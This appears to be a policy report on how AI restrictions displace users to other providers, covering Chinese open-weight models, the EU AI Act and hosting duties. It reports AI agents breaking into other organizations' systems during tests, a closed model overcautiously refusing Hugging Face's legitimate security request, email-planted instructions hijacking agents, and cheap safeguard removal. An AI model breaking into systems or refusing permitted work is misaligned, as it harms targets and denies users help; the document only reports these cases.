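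American developers' reports on misuse are unlikely to fill this gap, because a developer can see abuse only on its own service. Even if these developers reported more attackers each time, the share of attackers using open-weight models could still be rising. Investigators who examine breaches, as in South Korea, are better placed to find out, provided they record which model the attacker used.

Ordinary businesses face different risks, mainly that a criminal might take over an AI agent by planting instructions in an email it reads, or that a model might write insecure code. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 resisted such takeovers better than other open-weight models but less well than the American closed models. The House report also cites researchers who found that some Chinese models write less secure code when a request mentions politically sensitive topics. These findings suggest somewhat higher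 risk for companies that give such models access to their email or code. But a company that runs a model on its own servers doesn't have to send customers' data to anyone.

Open-weight models can also prevent harm. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, which hosts the largest repository of these models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. A critic quoted in the article calls the benefit overstated because a hospital can't change tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

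The evidence is thin partly because governments have published few tests. A former State Department official, writing in Just Security, calls American testing of Chinese models "slow and sporadic". The official recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek R1 within a week of its release, but that the results then stayed inside the government for months. Until 2026, UK AISI had published results only for American systems.

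### Does restriction push risk out of sight?

Gomes's prediction that restricted users will move out of auditors' sight, described in the first section, is about limits on access to open-weight models, especially in poorer countries that can't train their own. The reasoning also applies to closed services. After users move, the authorities see less risk, but the risk itself has not fallen as much.

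Gomes compares three policies. The first is restriction alone. In the second, the government also offers a supervised alternative, such as subsidized access to monitored cloud services. This keeps more of the use where auditors can see it, although people who specifically want to avoid oversight still leave. Gomes prefers the third, in which models remain open and tamper-resistant devices in the chips that run them check how people use them, but concedes that chips already in use would stay outside such a system for years.

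The claim about visibility is well supported. Airbnb's use of Qwen and the hidden origin of Cursor's model became public only through a congressional investigation and an outside developer's research. Companies could use these models without public notice when no restriction was in place, which suggests that they could easily do so under one. Gomes's other evidence is less direct. Chip smuggling shows that companies evade limits on hardware, and the two million models on Hugging Face show that alternatives exist, but neither shows how many users a restriction on AI services would displace.

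Lost visibility alone does not establish the claim about risk. Auditors cannot see an office worker summarizing contracts on a private laptop, but that use does almost no harm. By the first section's formula, if an outright ban pushed 60% of use to providers with a risk ratio of 1.5 and ended the rest, total harm would still fall by 10%, even though the authorities could see none of the remaining use. They might reasonably dislike that result, because they would be slower to notice if the harm began to grow.

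The effort needed to run a strong model is another reason to expect less displacement than Gomes does. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on some of Nvidia's most powerful data center chips, which few individuals own. Most people who wanted a model that good would have to rent it from a company, and a company can keep logs and obey the law. American hosting companies could therefore provide something like the supervised alternative in Gomes's second policy. The White House considered a similar order, which would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they could guarantee security, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026).

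This protection is getting weaker. Gomes cites a Stanford estimate that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, and smaller models now run on ordinary computers. A determined attacker may need only one capable machine. The effort mostly deters casual users, so a larger share of the people who still run their own models will have a strong reason to, good or bad.

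Gomes also argues that restricting open weights is misguided, because researchers have removed the safeguards from closed models whose developers let customers retrain them. Unlike the developer of an open-weight model, however, the developer of a closed model can still monitor a retrained version and withdraw it.

### Limits on government purchasing

The US has so far restricted Chinese models mainly in government. By February 2025, Texas, New York and Virginia had banned DeepSeek from state devices, according to Inside Global Tech (2025). A federal order followed on 24 July 2026, and the Department of Homeland Security published it on 20 October. It requires civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they have, including other companies' products built with DeepSeek, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). Agencies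 can request exceptions, and the order doesn't apply to national security systems.

The order binds buyers rather than providers, which makes it harder to escape by changing supplier. But it names only DeepSeek, so an agency could comply fully by switching to a model from Alibaba or Z.ai, even if that model carried the same risks. British internet users made a similar switch when courts blocked only The Pirate Bay. The order may also be hard to enforce where it reaches into other companies' products. *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) calls tracing them a major challenge, and an agency that bought a tool like Cursor might not know which model it used.

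Private use of Chinese models remains legal and is far larger than government use. The White House's voluntary framework for testing advanced models excludes open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Another article in Just Security describes broader measures that officials have floated, including emergency powers to restrict transactions involving Chinese models. The House committees want to bar Chinese models from all federal systems, from contractors' work for the government and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. In July, 179 technology founders and companies urged the White House to preserve access to open-weight models, warning that broad restrictions would raise start-ups' costs.

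A broad ban would reverse the usual direction of leakage, since companies would have to switch from cheap Chinese models to American ones or keep using the Chinese models unlawfully. DoorDash's answers suggest that large companies could usually comply quickly. Smaller companies would have less reason to comply, because they would have less to fear from inspectors and higher prices would hurt them more. They could also keep running the copies they have already downloaded.

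## The EU AI Act: a rule that also binds foreign providers

The EU's AI Act falls mainly on sellers, including companies with no office in Europe, whereas American limits on Chinese models have so far fallen mostly on buyers. A provider can't escape the Act by moving abroad, and the Act often covers the foreign services Europeans might switch to. This should reduce leakage, as long as foreign providers obey. However, some hold products back from Europe instead, and the EU has little leverage over developers that give their models away.

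### Whom the Act binds

The Act applies to anyone who puts an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based, according to the amended text of *Article 2* on artificialintelligenceact.eu. It also applies to foreign companies that sell no AI in the EU if people there use the output of their systems.

Suppose a Belgian employer sends job applications to a company in India, whose AI system ranks the candidates and returns a list. Only the system's output enters the European market. *Recital 22*, in the AI Act's explanatory preamble, describes a similar arrangement and extends the law to it "to prevent the circumvention of this Regulation". Like a border carbon adjustment, the Act applies according to where the customer is rather than where production takes place.

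The wording leaves some doubt about how far this goes. *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope, part 2* (2024) notes that the preamble covers output "intended to be used" in the EU, while the article covers output that is "used" there. If the Indian company ranked candidates for a Canadian client, who passed the list to a Belgian subsidiary without mentioning it, the article's wording would seem to cover the Indian company, but the preamble's would not. The article is the legally binding text, but courts use preambles to interpret articles.

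Private individuals have no duties under the Act when they use AI for purely personal purposes. If a European runs a downloaded model at home, only the developer has duties, and the developer may be outside the EU.

### Open-weight models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, roughly those that can generate language, images or video and took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, their providers must document each model for the authorities and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Foreign providers must also appoint a representative in the EU.

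Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties and need no representative. They lose the exemption if the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Every provider of a model with systemic risk, whether the model is open or closed, must also test it for serious risks, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

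The exemption also depends on the license. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) excludes licenses that require commercial users, or companies with many customers, to sign a separate agreement. Some leading Chinese developers have recently added such terms, according to the House committees' investigation. If the Commission applies its guidelines strictly, those developers will have to provide the full documentation even for their smaller models.

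Suppose a French software company downloads an open-weight model from a Chinese developer with no presence in the EU and builds it into a product. Uploading a model to a public repository from which Europeans can download it counts as putting it on the EU market, so the Chinese developer, not the repository's owner, is the model's provider. The French company has duties only for its own product.

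That changes if the developer has clearly ruled out use of the model in the EU. The French company then becomes the model's provider and takes on all of a provider's duties, including summarizing training data it has probably never seen. This rule prevents a developer from excluding the EU and leaving nobody responsible. It may also lead European companies to avoid such models.

The French company can also become the provider by modifying the model heavily. The European Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ operations, the threshold would be 10²⁴, far more than a company would need to adapt a model for customer support. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently meet the test.

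The numerical test is poorly suited to the modification that matters most for leakage, which is the removal of a model's safeguards. Removing them from Z.ai's newest model cost about $4,400, as the previous section described, a tiny fraction of the cost of training such a model. The numerical test therefore suggests that a stripped model doesn't qualify, but the Commission could argue that it does, because the guidelines ultimately look for a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

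### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, through its AI Office. The law firm WSGR explains that the office can demand documents, evaluate models, order a provider to reduce a risk and, in serious cases, have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% becomes the larger figure once turnover passes €500 million, and for Google's parent company, Alphabet, it would exceed €9 billion, according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

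Parts of the law do not apply yet. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025, including DeepSeek R1. The EU has also postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. The French company in the example may therefore have few duties for now, even if its product is high-risk.

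The office is also small for its task. Christoph cites a Pour Demain report that recommends at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. In March 2026 an official said large providers had been hesitant to share information, including the mandatory summary of training data (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). The EU also spent months asking for access to Anthropic's Mythos model before the company agreed in June, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

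The Act's first big test concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents broke into other organizations' systems during tests in summer 2026. The Commission sent both companies requests for information in October and may open formal investigations in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to these incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. But the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents attacked real companies. Both developers have at least replied to the Commission, so the Act appears to bind large American companies in practice as well as in law.

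The Commission could fine a developer that earns nothing in Europe but might struggle to collect. It could also order the developer to withdraw a model, but it could not retrieve copies people had already downloaded. Losing the European market is a much smaller threat to a company that gives its model away than to one that sells subscriptions there. Such a developer may in practice be an uncovered provider, even though the Act sets out its duties in detail.

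### Complying everywhere, making a European version, or withdrawing

A foreign provider that decides to obey can apply European rules to all its customers. The best-documented example comes from the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Apple and Google adopted its standards for their global markets, according to Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*

There is less evidence for the AI Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which gives them a simple way to show compliance. Meta has not signed, but the Act still binds it, and it can expect more requests for information. Signing doesn't show that a company treats customers outside the EU the same way. Some duties are hard to confine to Europe. If a developer tests a model for dangerous abilities and fixes what it finds, everyone who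 uses that model benefits. But a developer can easily limit other measures to European users, such as a notice that they are talking to a machine.

Alternatively, a company can make a separate European version. In June 2026 Apple announced a new assistant, Siri AI, which Europeans would get on Macs and Vision headsets but not on iPhones or iPads. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) attributes the delay to the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that makes the largest platforms give rivals equal access. The case is therefore not evidence of the AI Act's effect, but it shows that a company can vary a product by country and even by device.

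Apple and the Commission disagree about whether the law required the delay. Apple said it would have had to give rival assistants direct access to users' data without essential protections. A Commission spokesman replied that nothing in the law stops Apple from launching new products, and that Apple had simply asked for an 18-month exemption (ABC News, *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*, 2026). *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa* (van Genabith, 2026) reports that in October the Bloomberg journalist Mark Gurman described the delay as a way to put pressure on the Commission and thought it would last about five more months at best.

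OpenEvidence, an American company whose app helps doctors find and use medical research, withdrew altogether from the UK and EU. Telecare Aware's *OpenEvidence app access terminated in the UK and EU* dates the news to 28 April 2026. In its notice, which *OpenEvidence* (2026) reproduces, the company blames "mounting regulatory uncertainty" and names the AI Act "among other rules".

The Act can't be the whole explanation, because OpenEvidence also left the UK, where the Act doesn't apply. In April the high-risk requirements were still due to start in August, and the EU had not yet agreed to postpone them. In its notice, OpenEvidence also invited users to make their voices heard. A company that wants a law changed has a reason to blame its departure on that law, so neither this notice nor Apple's statement is good evidence of what compliance would have cost.

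These responses have very different effects on total harm. Suppose a foreign provider handles 1,000 uses a year in Europe and 4,000 elsewhere, each use causes 1 unit of harm, and compliance would cut the harm per use by 20%. If the provider complies, no users leave. If it withdraws, 70% of its European use moves to other tools and the rest stops.

| Provider's response | Change in harm from European use | Change in harm elsewhere | Total |
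|---|---|---|---|
| Complies everywhere | −200 | −800 | −1,000 |
| Makes a European version | −200 | 0 | −200 |
| Withdraws, and the substitutes are equally harmful | −300 | 0 | −300 |
| Withdraws, and the substitutes are 50% more harmful | +50 | 0 | +50 |

One provider that complies everywhere reduces harm as much as five that comply only in Europe, because Europe accounts for a fifth of the use. Withdrawal can also reduce harm more than a European version does, but only because 300 uses stop. If each of those uses was worth more than a third of a unit to the user, the European version is better overall.

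It is unclear what European doctors now use instead of OpenEvidence, and the risk depends on their choice. Doctors who return to a textbook or an ordinary medical database may lose time but face no new AI risk, while those who ask a general chatbot may get a worse-supported answer from a tool that nobody designed or checked for medical use. *Free, open and unaccountable?*, an article from the publisher Elsevier, says that AI is already part of daily work in many European clinics, and that much of it arrived without the scrutiny applied to new treatments. Elsevier sells medical information and gains if doctors distrust free tools, but if the article is right, switching to a general chatbot would be easy. The Act may even encourage that switch, because whether its high-risk rules apply depends partly on a system's intended purpose, and a general chatbot's developer may not intend it for diagnosis.

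European iPhone users can keep the older Siri, which can do less and so probably causes less harm, or install another company's assistant. Switching is not necessarily riskier, because the AI Act also binds other assistants sold in Europe. Delay matters more when the product is a frontier model, because open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only four to nine months. Europeans who had to wait that long for a closed model could by then find an open one about as good.

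Some providers stay in the market without fully complying. Italy's privacy regulator restricted the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in early 2025, and *DeepSeek One Year Later* (2026) found that the ban was still in force a year later. DeepSeek eventually took meaningful steps to fix the problems, but it was slower and more reluctant in Europe than elsewhere. The article concludes that access to a rich market does not always give regulators enough leverage over a foreign company. The case arose under the GDPR, but the AI Act relies on the same kind of leverage.

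### The Brussels effect and its critics

The first row of the table shows negative leakage through the de facto *Brussels effect*, introduced in the first section. Anu Bradford, the legal scholar who developed the theory, also describes a de jure form, in which other governments copy the EU's law, as California and Brazil partly did with the GDPR.

Crum emphasizes two of Bradford's conditions for the effect. The first, inelasticity, means that companies cannot escape the rules by moving their business to other markets. The second, non-divisibility, means that they find it hard or expensive to separate their European products from the rest. A large market helps because leaving it is costly.

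AI meets these conditions only partly. European customers stay in Europe, so a provider can't avoid the Act by moving elsewhere and still serve them. But OpenEvidence chose to forgo them, at least for a time. Divisibility varies by duty. Training a second frontier model for Europe would be extremely expensive, so duties that shape the model itself should spread beyond Europe. Features divide easily, as Apple's delay shows. Likewise, when ChatGPT returned to Italy in 2023, OpenAI offered its new form for objecting to data use only to Europeans.

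Siegmann and Anderljung's 2022 study is the most detailed case for a Brussels effect in AI. Crum describes them as particularly confident that the Act would influence regulation worldwide, through companies and governments. They wrote before the EU settled the final text and before ChatGPT made general-purpose models the center of the debate.

Crum also reports other scholars' doubts about the Act. Engler expected it to have some global influence, but thought companies would differ greatly in how well they could avoid its requirements, separate their European operations or lobby for lenient enforcement. Pagallo thought the Act was too ambiguous, and AI was changing too fast, for the Act to set a lasting standard. Almada and Radu object that the Act borrows its methods from product safety law, which they consider a weak way to protect fundamental rights. If they are right, the Act could spread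 around the world without reducing much of the harm it was meant to prevent.

Crum thinks regulators will borrow from one another rather than follow Brussels, partly because nobody yet knows which rules work. Politics has also become less favorable to the spread of EU rules. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the US and the UK declined to sign a statement on AI that echoed many of the Act's concerns. The Next Web reports that the EU fined Google $1 billion under the Digital Markets Act in July 2026, and that President Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs in response. A company that expects its own government to fight European rules has less reason to adopt them worldwide.

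Even where a company applies one standard everywhere, the Act may not be the only reason. Several American developers were testing their models for dangerous abilities before the Act's duties took effect.

### Competition between regulators

*AI regulation* (Lancieri, 2025) describes how governments and companies use rules strategically and identifies four directions this can take: regulatory arbitrage, fragmentation, harmonization within clubs of like-minded countries, and isolationism. Each affects leakage differently.

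Arbitrage here has its usual sense of companies exploiting laxer rules. After DeepSeek's success, European officials told CSIS, a Washington think tank, that they feared a race to the bottom in which companies would skip basic safeguards to release similar models quickly. If that happened, harm could rise even among users who never changed provider.

Under fragmentation, companies make different versions for different markets, as Apple did. Europeans may be safer, but nobody else benefits, and small providers may not be able to afford several versions. Making every country's rules equally weak would reduce fragmentation but would hardly help. Lancieri presents the choice as a trade-off between the two risks.

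A club works more like a large carbon coalition, where leakage falls as more countries join. According to Christoph, the EU, the US, the UK, Japan and South Korea belong to an international network developing shared methods for evaluating advanced AI. Shared tests would make it cheaper to comply in several countries at once, but members can still set different rules for models that fail. Isolationism would reduce switching to foreign services by blocking them, though China's gray market shows that some hidden demand would remain.

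Lancieri expects national interests to make harmonization difficult. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* summarizes the forecast as a largely fragmented world with occasional agreement. The evidence so far fits that forecast fairly well, but governments can change position quickly, and the EU has already delayed part of its own law.

### Do developers move away from strict rules?

Technology companies and some governments have warned for years that strict rules will drive AI development elsewhere. In May 2023 Reuters reported that OpenAI might leave the EU if the rules there proved too burdensome. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit in 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the industry "just as it's taking off". The academic Gikay also argues that the Act could drive innovation out of Europe. These warnings deserve some weight because companies know their own costs better than outsiders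 do, and because studies of carbon leakage found clearer evidence that investment shifted than that trade did.

OpenAI did not leave the EU. It signed the code of practice, and an OpenAI executive told The Next Web that the company had worked closely with the Commission on implementing the Act. Staying is only weak evidence that the company's warning was empty, because the warning may have helped to soften the law.

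*Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by the law professor Gilad Abiri, offers the fullest rebuttal. Abiri argues that countries gain little by dropping safety rules to move faster, because AI abilities spread quickly. For example, the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Abiri also argues that rules with clear duties can help developers by reducing uncertainty about liability, and that investment tends to flow toward regulated markets.

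The first argument is stronger, but it is about whether a lead lasts, not where developers work. On the second, Abiri acknowledges that much of the research is about environmental regulation. That research includes a review by Dechezleprêtre and Sato, which found generally small effects on competitiveness. Like the carbon studies, it is a poor guide to companies whose main assets are researchers and software. Also, the companies that say governance rules have streamlined their work may be the ones whose rules happened to suit them.

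The current location of AI developers also does not show whether strict rules drove the industry out of the EU. The AI Act will mostly police non-European companies, as The Next Web observed in July 2026, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were American companies long before the Act's duties began, so the Act cannot explain why they are not European. Mistral AI is weak evidence that strict rules do not drive companies away, since its founders set it up in Paris in 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the law, and it later signed the code of practice. A proper test would compare the number of AI companies starting in and leaving the EU, before and after the Act's adoption, with the same figures for a similar place without the Act.

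The Act gives developers less reason to leave Europe than the warnings suggest. A company that moves from Paris to San Francisco has the same duties for every model it sells in Europe, so it gains little by moving unless it also gives up its European customers. Europe would lose jobs and tax revenue if the company moved, but if it kept selling there, its users would have the same provider as before and the Commission could still fine it.

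## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares the cases on the factors that seem most likely to affect leakage. An empty cell means nobody appears to have measured that factor in that case.

| Case | What the rule restricted | Closest substitute | Cost of switching | How long it lasted | What researchers measured | Leakage found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon prices | Emissions from factories and power plants | Goods made where carbon is free | High for steel, low for electricity | Since 2005 in the EU | Harm (emissions) | Through trade in manufactures: median 3%, average 14% |
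| Local policing and crime prevention | Crime in chosen places | Nearby places | Moderate, with some risk | Varied | Harm (recorded crimes) | Usually small; nearby areas often improved |
| Block on The Pirate Bay | One piracy site | Other piracy sites | Very low | From 2012 | Use (visits) | No rate, but no shift to legal services |
| Blocks on 19, then 53 piracy sites | The main piracy sites | Lesser-known sites, or paid services | Moderate | From 2013 and 2014 | Use (visits) | Partial; total piracy fell |
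| Reddit's sanctions | Two communities | The communities' own websites | Low | Open-ended | Use (posts), with signs of harm in the text | Partial; both communities shrank |
| American age checks | Pornography sites without checks | Sites that ignored the laws, or the same site through a VPN | Very low | Since 2023 | Interest (searches) and use (time) | 31% of searches, 50% of time |
| British age checks | Pornography sites without checks | Sites that ignored the law | Very low | Since July 2025 | Use (visits) | No rate; average traffic at unchecked sites was stable |
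| Character.AI's ban | Open-ended chats for under-18s | Other companion apps | Low, apart from losing a familiar character | Since November 2025 | | |
| Italy's order | ChatGPT | ChatGPT through a VPN | Low at home, higher at work | Four weeks | Interest (VPN searches) and use (analysts' reports) | |
| American companies' limits on China | ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini | The same models from resellers | Low | Years; stricter since July 2024 | Use (wording of scientists' papers) | No rate; scientists there used ChatGPT more than those with legal access |
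| American chip controls | Advanced AI chips for China | Smuggled chips, or chips rented abroad | High | Since October 2022 | Use (estimated number of chips) | Roughly 22% to 66%, without rented chips |
| Fable 5 order | Anthropic's two newest models | Anthropic's older Opus 4.8 | Very low | 19 days | Use (tokens and code changes) | No rate; many users fell back on Opus 4.8 |
| Chinese open-weight models in the US | DeepSeek, for federal agencies only | Other Chinese models, or small American ones | Usually low | Since July 2026 | Use and downloads, mostly by private users | None; no rule prompted private users to move |
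| EU AI Act | AI sold in the EU that does not meet its standards | Downloaded models from developers with no European business | Low for those able to run them | General-purpose rules enforced since August 2026 | | |

The percentages are not directly comparable because the carbon figures concern harm, the age-check figures concern searches and viewing time, and the chip figures depend on a guess about what China would have bought. The conditions also tend to occur together. For example, researchers measured harm directly only for carbon and crime, where moving usually takes some effort. Comparing rows therefore can't isolate the effect of any one condition. Comparisons within one setting are better evidence, but few exist.

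### Conditions that raise or lower leakage

Covering more of the market seems to reduce leakage. The British piracy blocks are the best evidence, because courts in the same country first blocked one site and later many. Carbon models support the same conclusion. The American age-check laws covered every pornography site on paper but still leaked. About half of viewing took place on sites that ignored the laws, so their coverage was narrow in practice. The Fable 5 order fits this pattern less well. It bound only one company, yet the programmers whose work researchers could follow went back to that company's older model.

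Danaher and colleagues suggest that a wave of blocks makes users search harder and may also convince them that the authorities are serious about piracy, though the evidence mainly supports the search explanation. If fear of enforcement also matters, an equally broad AI rule may achieve less, because someone who switches to an uncovered chatbot usually breaks no law. The size of the effect also depends on which users are counted. According to the Technology Policy Institute, the 2014 blocks cut piracy by 22% among the people they affected but by 16% across all users, so forecasts of total harm should use the smaller figure.

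Close substitutes raise leakage if the rule doesn't cover them, as with piracy and pornography sites. In Italy, China and many of the American states with age checks, the closest substitute was the restricted product itself, which people reached through a VPN or a reseller. Chinese companies paid smugglers a markup for Nvidia's chips although they could buy Chinese ones. A large gap in quality between a product and its rivals therefore does little to prevent leakage if people can still get the original. But a close substitute can reduce leakage if the covered provider owns it, as with Anthropic's Opus 4.8.

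Use of a substitute can grow without leakage. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* notes that use of both open-weight and closed models grew after R1 was released, so the new models did not simply replace the old ones.

Effort seems to hold people back in several cases. Steelmakers and local criminals mostly stayed where they were, and Italian financial analysts, whose employers often prohibit VPNs, used AI less during the ban. Chip smuggling doesn't fit this pattern. It is expensive and can lead to prosecution, yet on the middle estimate it replaced between a fifth and two-thirds of the chips that China lost. People weigh the effort against what they gain, and an AI company gains far more from a shipment of chips than a casual user does from a chatbot, so making it harder to switch probably deters casual users much more than determined ones.

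A safety standard should cause less leakage than a ban, because it displaces only the users who dislike the change rather than all of them. The cases offer limited support for this, since most are bans or withdrawals. Searches for VPNs faded quickly in Louisiana, where Pornhub added age checks and remained available. Measured leakage from carbon prices is also fairly low. Firms can stay if they pay the carbon price or cut their emissions, though heavy industry has other reasons not to move.

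Safety measures can still drive users to other providers. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face first asked a closed American model to help analyze the attack. The model's safeguards mistook this legitimate, urgent request for attempted hacking and refused it, so Hugging Face used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on its own machines, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*. No law required those safeguards, and one incident doesn't show how often this happens, but a rule that made refusals more common would probably produce more such cases. A safety standard might also drive away a more harmful mix of users than a ban does, because the people who most dislike safeguards include those the safeguards are meant to stop.

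### The first weeks and the following years

Short-lived rules mostly show what people do with the alternatives already available. Kreitmeir and Raschky say their evidence from Italy covers only the very short run, because the ban was brief and fairly easy to get around. Estimates of lost work disagree even for that period. *Beyond Code* puts the immediate fall in Italian developers' productivity at 8.7%, whereas Kreitmeir and Raschky's larger sample shows a small rise in overall output. The studies measure work differently, but both count developers who regained ChatGPT through a VPN as having lost it, which makes the effect of losing access look smaller than it was.

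People can also move before a rule takes effect. The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access* revealed that officials were preparing limits on rented chips, and Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* reported that industry might see the rule as soon as September 2026. The final rule came out in mid-November. Chinese companies had time to sign contracts or move work before then, and a comparison that began in November would miss any companies that did.

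How long suppliers the rules don't cover take to grow depends on what they have to build. Danaher and colleagues contrast earlier studies of two piracy shutdowns. Megaupload stored pirated films on its own servers, and sales of big films rose after the authorities closed it. The German site Kino.to only collected links to films stored elsewhere, and several new link sites replaced it.

Companion apps and resellers resemble Kino.to, because a developer can rebuild one around a model that still exists, and one companion app developer needed just three weeks. Replacing a closed frontier model is much harder, since the cost of training at the frontier grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Governments can't shut down an open-weight model as they did Megaupload, because nobody can remove every copy.

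Governments may respond more slowly than users but on a larger scale. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) quotes Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, who expected Chinese models to become an attractive back-up for some uses after the Fable 5 order. Leicht also thought no other country was close enough to the US in data centers or chip production to worry Washington. Kerry's *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* (2026) points to other countries' growing ambitions to control their own AI. Both pieces were written within three weeks of the order, so these are expectations rather than measurements. Carbon research gives some reason to take them seriously, because it found clearer effects on investment than on trade.

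Leakage can also shrink if regulators bring more suppliers under the rule. Ofcom did this by investigating pornography sites, and the US tried to do it by extending its chip controls to data centers abroad.

### Duties on companies that host models

Many people who move to an open-weight model still rent the computers that run it. A government can therefore regulate the companies that host models, whoever developed them. *Governing Through the Cloud* proposed an early version of this in 2024. Cloud companies would secure their data centers, verify who their largest customers are, record how much computing each uses, and cut off those who break the rules. They already collect much of this information for billing. The proposal covers very large customers at the frontier of AI and excludes services that offer ready-made models.

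*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) extends the idea to ordinary use. It assesses 20 ways to govern a model while it is running, including customer identity checks, output filters, rate limits and off-switches. A single country could make some use of 16 of them, and seven would be its main tools. All seven bind cooperative companies inside its territory but miss powerful organizations that host models on their own infrastructure and foreign providers that don't sell there.

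Cloud platforms have ten main tools by Ansari's count, because every request passes through their systems. For example, Google's cloud keeps prompts and answers for certain Claude models for 60 days, regardless of Anthropic's practice. These counts reflect one author's judgment. A second rater checked seven of the 20 ratings of technical readiness, but nobody else checked the ratings of what governments and platforms can do. The point about self-hosting hardly depends on the ratings, though, because a model on a private machine sends no requests through a platform.

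AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) describes two companies that use Alibaba's Qwen models. Airbnb says it runs Chinese models only through approved American service providers, so a duty on hosting providers would cover its use. The duty would not cover Thomson Reuters, which runs its retrained version of Qwen entirely on its own infrastructure.

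The most obvious drawback is the loss of privacy. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites the objection that identity checks on cloud customers conflict with privacy rules. It also says that misuse may be hard to detect from a customer's pattern of computing alone. Inspecting individual requests would reveal more, but Ansari considers that closer to surveillance of communications than to financial reporting.

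Strict duties can also make hosts stop offering a model. The White House's plan would have required hosts of Chinese models to give security guarantees and made them liable for breaches, but officials who feared it would stifle innovation blocked it, Axios reports. If the plan had gone ahead and hosts had dropped the models, some customers would probably have run them privately or rented them from foreign hosts, and American authorities would have seen less of that use.

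*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that a customer turned away by one provider can also split the work among several, and that each provider's records cover only its own customers. *Governing Through the Cloud* predicts that this will be hard for developers training a new frontier model, who might need more than ten providers to stay below a well-chosen limit. It would be much easier for someone who only wants to use an existing model, because that takes far less computing.

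### Conditions on market access

A government can reach foreign suppliers by making approval a condition of selling in its market. Just Security proposes that the US admit any AI model, Chinese or American, only after it passes tests for hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control. Officials could withdraw a model if later tests found a flaw. China already requires developers to submit models for screening before offering them to the public, though it screens for forbidden content.

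The drawbacks include the burden of testing and the loss of products whose developers refuse to take part. OpenEvidence chose to leave Europe, although the AI Act was only one of the reasons it gave. Requiring tests before a model enters the market also works poorly for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. In practice, the requirement would bind companies that host the model or build products with it, but private users could ignore it.

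The US has been reluctant to go this far. By August 2026, Congress had not passed even a bill to stop federal agencies from using foreign adversaries' AI, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*.

In November the Trump administration was considering a milder measure, requiring American companies that use Chinese models to say so on their websites. AsiaOne could not establish whether the idea had much support. Disclosure would cause companies some embarrassment and would not make any model safer, but it would make leakage easier to measure by revealing use that currently appears in no public data.

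### Supervised alternatives

Displaced users are less likely to choose an unsupervised provider if they have an acceptable supervised one, such as the subsidized, monitored cloud services that Gomes suggests. Gomes doesn't measure this effect, but the later piracy blocks offer some support for it, since paid streaming services gained users when piracy fell.

The government has to pay for the subsidy and the monitoring, and some harm continues on the supervised service. Security teams like Hugging Face's might instead use a model with fewer restrictions, available only to organizations that pass a background check. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 in roughly this way. Such checks take time, and small organizations may fail to qualify. A stolen account would also give an attacker a more capable tool than the public version.

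Gomes prefers safeguards built into chips, which could eventually reach self-hosted models too. Gomes compares the transition to the phase-out of ozone-destroying chemicals, in which governments changed new production first. Gomes also warns that overly detailed rules would cause false alarms and extra costs, which could push users toward hardware without the safeguards.

### Agreement among several countries

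When more countries adopt a rule, users have fewer places to go to avoid it. *Governing Through the Cloud* predicts that dangerous projects in particular will move if one country acts alone, and proposes a club whose member countries get advanced chips only if they supervise their cloud companies. The American rule of November 2026 uses similar leverage over chips but does not require other countries to agree.

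A club could reduce American chip companies' sales and weaken America's technological lead. It would work only while the US and its allies control the production of advanced chips. Reporting on foreign customers would also cause privacy disputes between governments. To limit these disputes, *Governing Through the Cloud* suggests that cloud companies could report to the government of the allied country where a customer is based.

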